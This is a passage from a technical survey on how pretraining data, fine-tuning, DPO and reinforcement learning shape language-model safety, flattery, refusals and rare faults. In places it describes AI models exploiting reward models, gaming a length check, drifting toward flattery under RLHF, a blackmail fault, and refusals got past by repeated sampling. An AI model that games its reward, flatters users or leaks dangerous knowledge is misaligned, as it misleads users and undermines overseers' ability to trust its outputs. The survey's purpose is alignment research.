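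They then applied several methods of reducing toxicity and used an automatic classifier to rate the models' outputs from 0 to 100. In the table, "steering" means shifting the model's internal activations in a chosen direction while it generates text.

| Treatment after pretraining | Toxigen, clean data | Toxigen, 10% toxic data | Real Toxicity Prompts, clean data | Real Toxicity Prompts, 10% toxic data |
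|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 |
| Prompt asking for respectful text | 32.1 | 29.1 | 31.0 | 24.8 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 | 28.0 | 25.8 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 | 29.7 | 13.0 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 |

The model trained on toxic text was more toxic than the clean model at first, but less toxic after every treatment. DPO lowered its Toxigen score by 22 points and the clean model's by less than 3. Too much toxic text reduced the benefit. With 20 percent toxic text, the score after DPO was 29.3.

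This is hard to reconcile with the exchange rate between prior and reward, which implies that more toxicity in the prior should leave more in the final policy. But the exchange rate assumes that training reaches the optimum, and a model may fail to get there if it can't tell toxic text from other text. Li, Chen and colleagues give some evidence for this explanation. Simple classifiers detected toxicity about one percentage point more accurately from the activations of a model trained with 25 percent toxic data than from those of a model trained on clean data. In a toy network with more features than dimensions, a rare feature overlapped less with the others as its share of the data grew. When a feature overlaps little with others, a developer can change it without affecting them much.

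The difference in recognition is small compared with the difference after DPO, so there may be other causes. The models with toxic data also trained on more text overall, because the amount of clean text stayed the same. The models were small, and all the toxic text came from one forum. Still, the result fits the experiments on labelled pretraining, in which the base model trained only on safe text was the least safe under ordinary sampling.

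Dangerous knowledge can be left out of the training data, since a model that never learned a fact doesn't need to be steered away from it. Tice and colleagues suggest adding more text about good conduct, putting existing discussion of misaligned AI into a better context, and filtering out only the especially harmful material.

### Differences that appear only after optimization

A change to the prior can also affect later training without showing up in tests beforehand. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) made six copies of a partly trained OLMo 2 1B model and trained each on 500 million tokens of a different kind of text. One copy got ordinary web text, and another got safety text, which consisted of harmful requests with unsafe draft answers and critiques or revisions of those answers. All six then went through identical supervised fine-tuning and DPO.

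After fine-tuning, the web and safety models were within about a point of each other on refusals, general ability and following instructions. DPO on general preference data then cut the rate of refusing harmful requests by 32.2 points for the web model and 24.0 for the safety model. On one set of unsafe prompts, the rates fell by 51.9 and 35.7 points, respectively. The other four kinds of text gave little or no protection, even though one consisted of documents about values and how AI models should behave.

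The safety text protected refusals only if it was the last text the model trained on before fine-tuning. This protection also appeared with reinforcement learning on a mathematical task and in a second family of models, but it almost disappeared when the safety text was only a few hundredths of a percent of the preceding training data.

These results are a reason for caution about model spec midtraining and similar two-stage methods, even where they have worked well. A developer who tests the prior right after supervised fine-tuning may discard a set of documents that would have helped later, or keep one whose benefit won't last.

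### How developers combine the stages

Developers of frontier models typically work on both stages and add controls at run time, according to *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026). Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes one such combination in unusual detail. Beam, the company's first open-weight model, has 501 billion parameters.

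Reflection AI filtered sexual content and personal information out of the pretraining data. From the midtrained model it then made two specialized models, one for reasoning and work as an agent and the other for safety, accuracy and helpfulness. The second went through these steps:

1. A model that could see the company's safety policy wrote reasoning and answers for harmful requests, attempted jailbreaks, and harmless requests that looked harmful. A judge discarded the bad answers.
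2. Another model rewrote the reasoning so that it no longer recited the policy. Supervised fine-tuning used the results without showing the policy, and safety examples made up 1.6 percent of its data.
3. Reinforcement learning rewarded refusing harmful requests or redirecting them, and answering harmless ones. The judge saw the context of each request, such as the intent behind a jailbreak. Safety tasks made up 5 percent of this training.
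4. A final model generated its own responses and learned to match the probabilities of whichever specialized model suited the task.

Relative to the fine-tuned model, reinforcement learning in step 3 increased refusals of harmful requests by 8.3 percent but reduced compliance with harmless ones by 10.5 percent, so measuring only refusals would have overstated its benefit. The merging in step 4 then lowered refusals by 4.4 percent and raised compliance by 9.9 percent. If these changes compound, the final model refuses 3.5 percent more harmful requests than the fine-tuned model and complies with 1.6 percent fewer harmless ones.

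The report also shows why each stage depends on the other. Reflection AI wanted Beam to admit ignorance when it couldn't recall a fact, but the model rarely did, so reinforcement learning had almost no such responses to reward. The team therefore fine-tuned it on a mix of two-thirds admissions of ignorance and one-third correct answers. An earlier version of Beam had produced these examples, so they reflected which facts the model could recall. Reinforcement learning then gave 1 for a correct answer, 0.5 for admitting ignorance and 0 for a wrong answer, so answering had the higher expected reward only if the model was more than 50 percent likely to be right.

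Before this training, when Beam reasoned at length, it gave wrong answers to 41 percent of the questions it declined when reasoning briefly. After the training, that share fell to 12 percent.

Reflection AI gives a formula for how quickly reinforcement learning changes a behavior. If p is the share of responses that show it, its log odds grow at a rate of roughly

c × g × p(1 − p)

where g is the behavior's reward advantage over the alternatives, in standard deviations, and c is a constant for the training recipe. With a constant g, going from 1 to 50 percent takes about eight times as long as going from 10 to 50 percent. A few examples in the fine-tuning data can thus save a lot of reinforcement learning, even if both routes lead to the same optimum. A closely related formula, with its constant fitted to one run, predicted the reward gains across 318 runs with a correlation of 0.79.

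But a model's score before reinforcement learning doesn't fully predict how fast it will improve. When the team made the reasoning in its chat examples more concise, the fine-tuned model's rating in conversation stayed the same, but the model improved much faster under the same reinforcement learning. Lu and colleagues found something similar with pretraining text.

Reflection AI collected new human judgments every two weeks on responses from the latest versions of the model to keep the reward model accurate. At first, people mostly wanted answers to cover the whole question, but later they gave more weight to focus. The team's first attempt at this training peaked early and then collapsed because the policy exploited the reward model.

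Beam is a case study, so it can't show how much each part contributed. Reflection AI published no version without the pretraining filter, for example.

The stages can also be combined. In *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026) express reinforcement learning with a pass-or-fail reward as imitation of the model's own correct answers, each weighted by 1 divided by the model's success rate on that prompt. The same loss then covers documents and the model's own samples, so a developer can mix them in any proportion. In tests on reasoning puzzles with a 124-million-parameter model, mixing midtraining data into reinforcement learning gave higher accuracy than separate stages for the same amount of computation. They didn't test preferences, but a developer could keep documents about good conduct in the mixture, which might stop their effect from fading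 during reinforcement learning.

### An experiment that separates the effects

To find out what each stage contributes, a developer needs at least four models:

| | Supervised fine-tuning only | Supervised fine-tuning, then policy optimization |
|---|---|---|
| Original prior | A | C |
| Changed prior | B | D |

Suppose model A is trained without human preferences, B uses them only in the prior, C uses them only to optimize the final policy, and D uses them at both stages. Comparing B with A gives the effect of the prior, and comparing C with A gives the effect of optimization. If the prior matters more or less once optimization follows, the difference between D and C will not match the difference between B and A.

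The comparison should use log odds, because percentages can make the methods appear to interact when they don't. Suppose changing the prior multiplies the odds of good behavior by 4 and optimization multiplies them by 7.4, whatever the starting point. If A behaves well 10 percent of the time, B, C and D do so 31, 45 and 77 percent of the time. The combined gain of 67 points is larger than the sum of the separate gains, 21 and 35, so the methods seem to reinforce each other. If A starts at 60 percent, the others reach 86, 92 and 98 percent. The combined gain is now smaller than the sum of the separate gains, so the methods seem redundant. In log odds, the effects add in both cases.

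The data have to be equal as well. Both priors should train on the same number of tokens, with the original prior getting neutral documents of the same style and length in place of those about good conduct. Supervised fine-tuning, prompts and reward model should be identical. D also receives preferences twice, so it might win merely because it got more of them. Two further comparisons deal with this:

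- With a fixed budget of, say, 100,000 human judgments, spend all of them on the prior, all on the policy, or half on each.
- If both stages use the same reward at β = 1, also optimize the original prior at β = 0.5. If that model matches D, the second stage has only added strength.

Lu and colleagues come closest to the four-model design, but their DPO data weren't meant to teach refusals. Their three repetitions covered only the fine-tuning, DPO and evaluation, so they don't show how much the result depends on the pretraining run. A better test would repeat the whole sequence, including the pretraining that changes the prior.

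Measuring the interaction would need more repetitions than a simple comparison, because it combines the noise of four models. If repeated runs of each model vary with a standard deviation of 0.3 in log odds, the standard error of the interaction is about 0.35 with three runs per model and 0.2 with nine.

The tests should include situations far from the added documents, such as long agentic tasks if the documents describe conversations. Lu and colleagues removed test prompts that overlapped with their safety text, which is a sensible minimum. A judge not used in training should score the answers, and people should check a sample. The developer should run the tests after every stage and again after some unrelated fine-tuning, since an advantage for D could disappear or first appear then.

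## Which method to use for which error

An experiment with four models is expensive. A developer who wants to fix one fault can often learn enough by running the same test on existing checkpoints from each training stage, which shows where the fault appears, grows or shrinks.

### Locating the error

The comparison only works if the prompts, sampling settings and judge stay the same. Otherwise, a change of settings could easily look like an effect of training. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters gave unsafe answers to 31.7 percent of harmful requests with its reasoning mode off and 40.8 percent with it on, using the same weights.

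The test also needs enough responses to compare checkpoints precisely. If a fault appears in about 20 percent of 200 responses from each of two checkpoints, the difference between the two rates has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points. Reducing that to 3 points takes about 1,400 responses from each.

Google DeepMind ran a test of this kind by comparing SFT-only Gemini models with the released versions. It covered ethical dilemmas, harmful requests, harmless requests that look harmful, a programming task in which the model could cheat, and 50,000 anonymized prompts from real users. The two versions scored very similarly, which suggests that most of the safety-relevant traits tested come from pretraining and SFT, not from reinforcement learning. The researchers had expected otherwise, and they warn that later Gemini versions and other model families may differ.

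A reader of Google DeepMind's post pointed out that the comparison doesn't separate pretraining from SFT. Another reader suggested that the company's reinforcement learning for safety may have been weak. The result can't rule this out, because it shows only how much reinforcement learning changed these models, not how much it could have.

In Olmo 3, the effect of reinforcement learning on safety varied greatly with the training objective. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* tested versions of the model that went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning. On one benchmark, the base model gave unsafe answers 39 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for a version trained to follow instructions and 56 percent for a version trained on general tasks. The two versions' training data also differed, so the objective may not explain the whole gap between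 them.

If a fault is present after SFT, a developer can look for its source by swapping in data from another model that doesn't have the fault. Google DeepMind used this procedure to study date confusion and blackmail:

1. Fine-tune the original pretrained model on the other model's prompts and answers. If the fault remains, it probably comes from pretraining, or else neither dataset covers the situation.
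2. If the fault disappears, keep the new prompts but have a model from the original family answer them. If the fault returns, the answers carry it.
3. Mix the two sets of answers, using one set for a particular kind of prompt and the other set for the rest, to find out which answers matter.

Swapping can also find a fault that the model learns independently from many parts of the data. Deleting a few examples would miss it, because the model would still learn it from the rest.

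### Frequent faults that people recognize

Suppose 30 percent of an assistant's answers exceed the user's length limit. A few hundred samples are enough to reveal this error, and a simple program can check for it. Policy optimization works well here because most batches contain both good and bad responses to the same prompt. If the good responses score 2 higher in reward, the optimal policy at β = 0.5 exceeds the limit in only 0.8 percent of answers.

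If the fault first appears after SFT, it may take less work to have a better teacher rewrite the answers and use policy optimization only for what remains. Either way, the policy may learn to satisfy the judge in unwanted ways, such as stopping in the middle of an argument to stay under the length limit. People should therefore compare samples during training to catch this, as with any overoptimization.

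### Faults that raters miss or prefer

If raters can't tell a good response from a bad one, they give both the same reward, and the optimal policy keeps the two responses' relative odds from the prior. *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* applies this point to reasoning. Reward functions generally don't depend on a model's internal processing or its written reasoning, so the pattern of thought behind a rewarded answer may depend on which patterns the model started with. For example, an assistant might praise a good business plan because it checked the figures or because it guessed that the user wanted praise, and both patterns earn the same reward.

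Flattery is harder to remove because raters sometimes prefer it. According to *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026), Sharma and colleagues found that people in an Anthropic preference dataset were more likely to choose responses that matched the user's beliefs. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) notes that this preference remained after controlling for truthfulness and other qualities.

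They then tested whether reward models had learned the same preference. They took factual questions, added a mistaken belief from the user, and generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. On roughly 30 to 40 percent of the prompts, public reward models gave the answers that agreed with the user a higher average score.

Shapira and colleagues optimized for reward by sampling several answers from a fine-tuned model and keeping the one with the highest score. With more samples, flattery increased on the prompts where the reward favored agreement and decreased on the others. A developer who looks only at the average over all prompts could miss the increase. This difference between prompts may also help explain why preference training raised sycophancy in only some of Yang and colleagues' tests.

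For a single prompt, the effect of RLHF on flattery follows from the formula for the optimum:

odds of agreeing after = odds before × (average of exp(r/β) over agreeing answers) / (average of exp(r/β) over correcting answers)

The averages use the prior's own answers. Because the formula exponentiates the reward, a few very persuasive flattering answers can outweigh many poor ones. Suppose every correcting answer has a reward of 1, while 90 percent of agreeing answers have a reward of 0 and the other 10 percent have a reward of 4. Correcting answers have a higher average reward (1 versus 0.4). At β = 4, the odds of agreeing fall by about 9 percent, but at β = 1 they rise by a factor of 2.3. A developer who tests a reward at a weak setting, such as β = 4, and then strengthens it may therefore get the opposite result.

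Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest correction that prevents the increase. The developer subtracts a penalty from the reward of every answer that agrees with a false belief. The penalty is β times the logarithm of the ratio in the formula, or 0.85 in the example at β = 1.

This penalty only keeps flattery at the prior's level. If the prior agrees with mistaken users 60 percent of the time, so will the final policy. Increasing the penalty by another 2 would lower the rate to 17 percent, but any mistakes in the detector that decides which answers count as agreeing would also affect training more. Agreement is hard to detect when an answer endorses a belief only by what it leaves out. Changing the prior avoids part of this problem. One way to change it is to have a teacher that doesn't flatter write the answers to mistaken users' prompts.

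To find faults that raters miss, a developer needs questions with known answers. The developer should ask the assistant each question twice, once with a mistaken remark from the user and once without. Before training on the reward model, the developer should have it score matched pairs of answers, one agreeing with the mistake and one correcting it. Shapira and colleagues suspect that people who rate answers to their own questions reward more flattery, because they share the misconception in the question. They haven't tested this, but using independent raters is a simple precaution.

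### Faults too rare to sample

If a fault has probability p in each response, the chance of seeing it at least once in n independent responses is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a fault occurs once in a million responses, a sample of 100,000 responses has about a 10 percent chance of containing it. Raising that chance to 95 percent takes about 3 million responses. If a developer examines 100,000 responses and finds no faults, the true rate could still be about 30 in a million. At that rate, a service that produces 10 million responses a day would produce 300 faulty ones daily.

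Policy optimization has the same difficulty. A run that samples 100,000 responses will most likely never produce the one-in-a-million fault, so the reward can reduce the fault only indirectly, by changing similar behavior.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate the risk without waiting for a failure. They calculate the probability of a specific bad output directly from the model's token probabilities, so they can detect a one-in-a-million chance without drawing a million samples. They do this for many prompts, take the ten highest probabilities, and extrapolate to a larger number of prompts. In their formula, each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies −ln p by a constant factor, where p is the probability of the bad output for the worst prompt.

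For example, suppose the worst of 100 prompts produces the output with a probability of 10⁻⁶, and the worst of 1,000 prompts with a probability of 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third. If it shrinks by another third each time the number of prompts grows tenfold, the worst of 10,000 prompts would produce the output with a probability of about 0.2 percent, and the worst of 100,000 about 1.7 percent.

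When Jones and colleagues used 900 samples to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86 percent of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. The forecasts assume that users will write prompts like the testers', and they depend heavily on the ten prompts they are based on. They are most useful for deciding where to look further.

Producing examples of a rare fault is also difficult. *PosteriorBench* (Xun, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) compares ways of making a small Qwen model show a behavior more often while keeping the examples realistic. The researchers collected one billion responses from the model and labelled them for simple behaviors such as using profanity. The benchmark's 21 tasks include behaviors as rare as one in 100,000.

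Writing a system prompt that asked for the behavior took little compute, but the resulting examples differed greatly from natural ones. Methods that didn't train the model hardly improved beyond about 100,000 model calls. Fine-tuning on natural examples caught up with them only after about a million calls, most of which went into finding the examples. No method produced realistic examples with little compute, so a developer who trains against faults produced by a special prompt may not correct the form that users will encounter.

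It may help to find the situations where a rare fault is more common. If all cases of a one-in-a-million fault come from one prompt in 10,000, the fault occurs in 1 percent of responses to those prompts. Sampling about 300 such responses then gives a 95 percent chance of seeing the fault at least once, and policy optimization can penalize it when it appears.

If nobody can find those situations, changing the data is the better choice, because training by imitation doesn't require the model to show the fault first. In Tice and colleagues' test, documents about good conduct multiplied the odds of the aligned action by about 8. The same factor would reduce a one-in-a-million fault to one in 8 million, but nobody has shown that it holds for behavior this rare. Confirming the lower rate by sampling would take about 24 million responses without a fault. Where a single failure would be very harmful,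 the developer also needs a check that can stop the action during use.

### Wanted behavior that the prior almost never produces

An assistant may fail because it almost never produces the response people want. One can test for this before any optimization by sampling many responses to each prompt and counting how many contain the wanted behavior. If none of 1,000 responses to a prompt contains it, a training run that samples 16 responses to that prompt at a time will probably not produce it.

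DPO doesn't need to sample the behavior, since the preferred responses can come from elsewhere, but it can still fail. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026) describes three attempts to teach a small Portuguese-language model to refuse harmful requests. In one attempt, the training scores were nearly perfect, but the model refused none of 16 new harmful requests. With so few requests, the true refusal rate could still be as high as about 17 percent, but the contrast with the training scores is clear.

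The DPO loss compares how much the probabilities of two given responses have changed. Suppose the model starts out a million times more likely to comply than to refuse, and DPO makes refusal a thousand times more likely relative to compliance. At β = 1, this change corresponds to a predicted probability of 99.9 percent that people prefer the refusal, but the model is still a thousand times more likely to comply. A developer has to sample responses from the model to check its behavior, because the training scores don't show how often it refuses.

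### Whether reinforcement learning only sharpens the prior

Researchers disagree about how far reinforcement learning can take a model beyond its prior. They usually measure this with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. As Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, a 2025 study by Yang Yue and colleagues found that base models matched or beat versions trained with reinforcement learning when k was large. On this view, reinforcement learning mostly makes a model more reliable at producing solutions it could already find.

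*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) attributes this to problems at the edge of the model's ability, where every attempt may fail and leave nothing to reward.

In *From P(y|x) to P(y)*, Tan, Wang and colleagues (2026) accept this limit for ordinary reinforcement learning and try to loosen it. They first trained finished Qwen3 models to make their own wrong solutions less probable, leaving out the question when updating the weights, and then switched to ordinary reinforcement learning. The smaller model averaged 57.5 percent on six mathematics tests, compared with 55.8 percent for one ordinary method, and had a higher pass@k. Making the model's own correct solutions more probable without the question instead lowered performance.

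*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) directly tested whether sharpening explains the gain. On 120 hard competition problems, reinforcement learning raised the pass@1 of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model from 10.0 to 19.3 percent. Sampling from a sharpened version of the base model's distribution did not consistently improve results on such problems, but it added 2 to 4 points on easier ones.

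The base model then wrote the solutions, with the trained model supplying the next token wherever the two models' top choices differed. These substitutions, at about 4 percent of positions, recovered 90.5 percent of the gain. Making the base model start with "Alright", as the trained model does, recovered 35 percent. Using the base model's top choice at the points of disagreement worked much less well than using the trained model's.

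So reinforcement learning taught the model to make some choices that it wouldn't have made through sharpening alone, though it already had most of the ability to carry them out. Training also seems to have made the model lose some solutions. Given 256 attempts, the combination of the two models solved 67.5 percent of the problems, while the trained model solved 61.4 percent.

The strongest opposing results come from earlier in training. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) trained a 1-billion-parameter model from scratch and applied reinforcement learning to its intermediate checkpoints. After only 4 billion tokens of pretraining, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 on grade-school mathematics from about 2 to 18 percent, and it also raised pass@32. When they first fine-tuned the model on worked solutions, reinforcement learning still raised pass@1 but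 slightly lowered pass@32. They suspect that the fine-tuning had already taught the model solutions to the same questions, so there was less left to discover.

Some runs on the earliest checkpoints failed to improve, and the method worked less well on harder problems. Improving the prior by adding 10 billion tokens of mostly mathematical and reasoning text to pretraining increased the gain from reinforcement learning much more than quadrupling the model's size did.

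Shen and colleagues studied the question with chess, where they could check every move. They pretrained models on human games, fine-tuned them on examples of reasoning about moves, and rewarded them for solving puzzles. On easy puzzles, training mostly strengthened correct moves the model already preferred. On hard ones, it sometimes raised a correct move from below 5 percent probability into the model's top three, but it also reinforced wrong moves. Pass@1 rose, while for the larger models pass@16 stayed nearly flat or fell slightly.

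They found that starting reinforcement learning from a weakly pretrained model gave little benefit for the same total computation. This doesn't necessarily conflict with Bansal and colleagues' early gains, because their pretraining data was rich in mathematics, their problems were easy, and their runs continued until improvement stopped.

Much of the dispute depends on how rare a solution must be before it counts as new. A chess move with a probability of 5 percent has a 56 percent chance of appearing at least once in 16 attempts, so ordinary reinforcement learning can find it. A solution with a probability of 0.1 percent has only a 1.6 percent chance. Even when pass@32 increases, training may have made rare solutions common rather than creating new ones, because the base model would usually miss a solution this rare in 32 attempts.

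"Only sharpening" is therefore too narrow a description, because training can make rare behavior more common and change the model's choices at important points. But these experiments don't show that ordinary reinforcement learning can directly produce behavior that the prior practically never produces. A curriculum may reach such behavior in steps, if success on easier problems makes the parts of a harder solution more probable. All of this work uses answers that a program can check, so it provides little evidence about reaching rare behavior with a reward model trained on human preferences.

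When the wanted behavior is too rare, a developer can add examples of it to the SFT or midtraining data, as Reflection AI did with admissions of ignorance. Bansal and colleagues found that a base model's pass@k was a good predictor of its performance after reinforcement learning.

Another way is to make the behavior more common only during training. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* describes a method that gives the model a system prompt asking it to refuse harmful requests and help with harmless ones. The judge scores the responses without seeing the system prompt, and the researchers remove it for testing. With 30 training prompts, the method made a 3-billion-parameter reasoning model safer in ordinary use while largely preserving its mathematical ability.

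### Dangerous knowledge

Refusals can hide knowledge without removing it. Jones and colleagues found that models which refuse a dangerous request most of the time may still provide useful instructions if someone samples often enough. If each attempt has a one in 10,000 chance of success, 10,000 attempts have a 63 percent chance of at least one success. If policy optimization lowers the chance per attempt tenfold, the chance of at least one success falls to about 10 percent.

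When the error is that a model reveals dangerous information, filtering the pretraining data is the better method because the model can't reveal a fact that it never learned and can't work out. To check the filter, a developer should test the pretrained model, which hasn't yet learned to refuse, and then briefly retrain a copy on related text to see how quickly the knowledge returns. Filtering is harder to undo than the alternatives, but someone with the weights and suitable data can still reverse it with little training. The model can still use dangerous information that a user supplies.

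A developer who discovers after pretraining that a model has dangerous knowledge may be unable to afford another run. The practical options are then to train the model to refuse, check its outputs and control access to its weights, but none of these removes the knowledge.

### Conduct that depends on context

Some behavior is right in one situation and wrong in another. A writer may ask for harsh criticism of a manuscript, while someone who shares a poem written for a funeral probably doesn't want it. A filter that removes harsh criticism everywhere would make the assistant worse for the writer.

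Policy optimization suits this problem because each prompt has its own optimum. The same sentence can earn a high reward in one conversation and a low one in another, if the judge sees the whole conversation. Supervised examples can also teach the distinction, but they need to include both kinds of conversation.

*What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?* (2026) gives some evidence that preference training helps here. It tested successive checkpoints of the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3.1. When researchers showed the SFT checkpoint more examples of compliance with harmless requests, it also became more willing to comply with harmful ones. They found no such effect in the checkpoints after DPO and after reinforcement learning. The result comes from one model family, and the cause is still unclear.

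The test should use pairs of prompts that differ only in the relevant context, and the developer should report both kinds of error. Otherwise a model that refuses everything would look perfectly safe.

### Good behavior that doesn't carry over

A model may behave well in the situations it was trained on and badly elsewhere. To detect this, a developer has to decide what counts as a new situation. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) separate the topic of a request from its task. They combined three topics (medicine, finance and sports) with four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarization), and fine-tuned models on harmful answers from one of the 12 combinations at a time.

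The harmful behavior spread more strongly to other topics with the same task than to other tasks on the same topic. If good behavior spreads in a similar way, a developer who trains an assistant to give honest medical advice would get a harder test from asking it to critique a medical study or summarize a patient's records than from asking it for financial advice.

Retraining on good answers from almost any combination brought the harmful behavior close to zero on a broad set of prompts. This is encouraging, but the models had learned good behavior before the researchers damaged it, and recovering that behavior may be easier than extending newly learned behavior.

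The most promising method for new situations is to combine varied demonstrations with documents that explain the reasons behind them. An explained principle can apply to prompts outside the reward's training set, which the reward does not act on directly. Later training can weaken the documents' effect, so the developer should repeat the test on the final model.

### Mistakes of the judge

Switching between filtering, weighting and RLHF doesn't fix a judge that is wrong, so the developer has to find the judge's mistakes first.

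A judge's overall accuracy can hide a serious fault. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 test comparisons involve a mistaken user, and the judge gets 35 of those wrong but only 5 percent of the others. Its overall accuracy is about 92 percent, yet it picks the wrong answer in 70 percent of the comparisons where flattery is a risk. The developer should measure accuracy separately for each kind of error, checking the judge's choices against facts or careful human review.

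Having the model write its own responses doesn't solve the problem either. Askin and colleagues trained models on the models' own responses and used a misaligned teacher only to score each token. The misalignment still transferred, and more strongly than when the models imitated the teacher's answers.

The same mistake can also corrupt the evaluation. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* used the same model as the judge during safety training and in the evaluation afterwards, and acknowledges that other judges have yet to confirm the improvement. A different judge is a better check, but two models may share a bias, so people should examine the cases where the judges disagree and a random sample of those where they agree. If the judge is wrong, the developer has to correct the judge's instructions, data or access to facts before using it at either stage.

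| Error | Test | Method | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent and easy to recognize | A few hundred ordinary samples at each stage | Policy optimization; better SFT answers if the fault starts there | The policy exploits the judge |
| Missed or preferred by raters, such as flattery | Questions with known answers, with and without a mistaken remark | Correct the reward; replace answers in the prior | Subtle agreement escapes detection |
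| Too rare to sample | Forecasts from output probabilities; a search for situations where it is common | Train on those situations; otherwise change the data and add checks during use | Nobody can confirm a very low rate |
| Wanted behavior missing from the prior | Many samples per prompt before optimization | Add examples, then optimize the policy | The model imitates the examples without generalizing |
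| Dangerous knowledge | Questions to the pretrained model; brief retraining | Filter the pretraining data | Retraining or a supplied document restores access |
| Right in one context, wrong in another | Paired prompts that differ only in context | Policy optimization with a judge that sees the context | Too many refusals, or too few |
| Good behavior that doesn't carry over | New tasks as well as new topics | Varied demonstrations with documents that explain them | Later training weakens the effect |
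| Mistakes of the judge | Accuracy for each kind of error; independent human review | Repair the judge before using it at either stage | Judges and people share the same bias |
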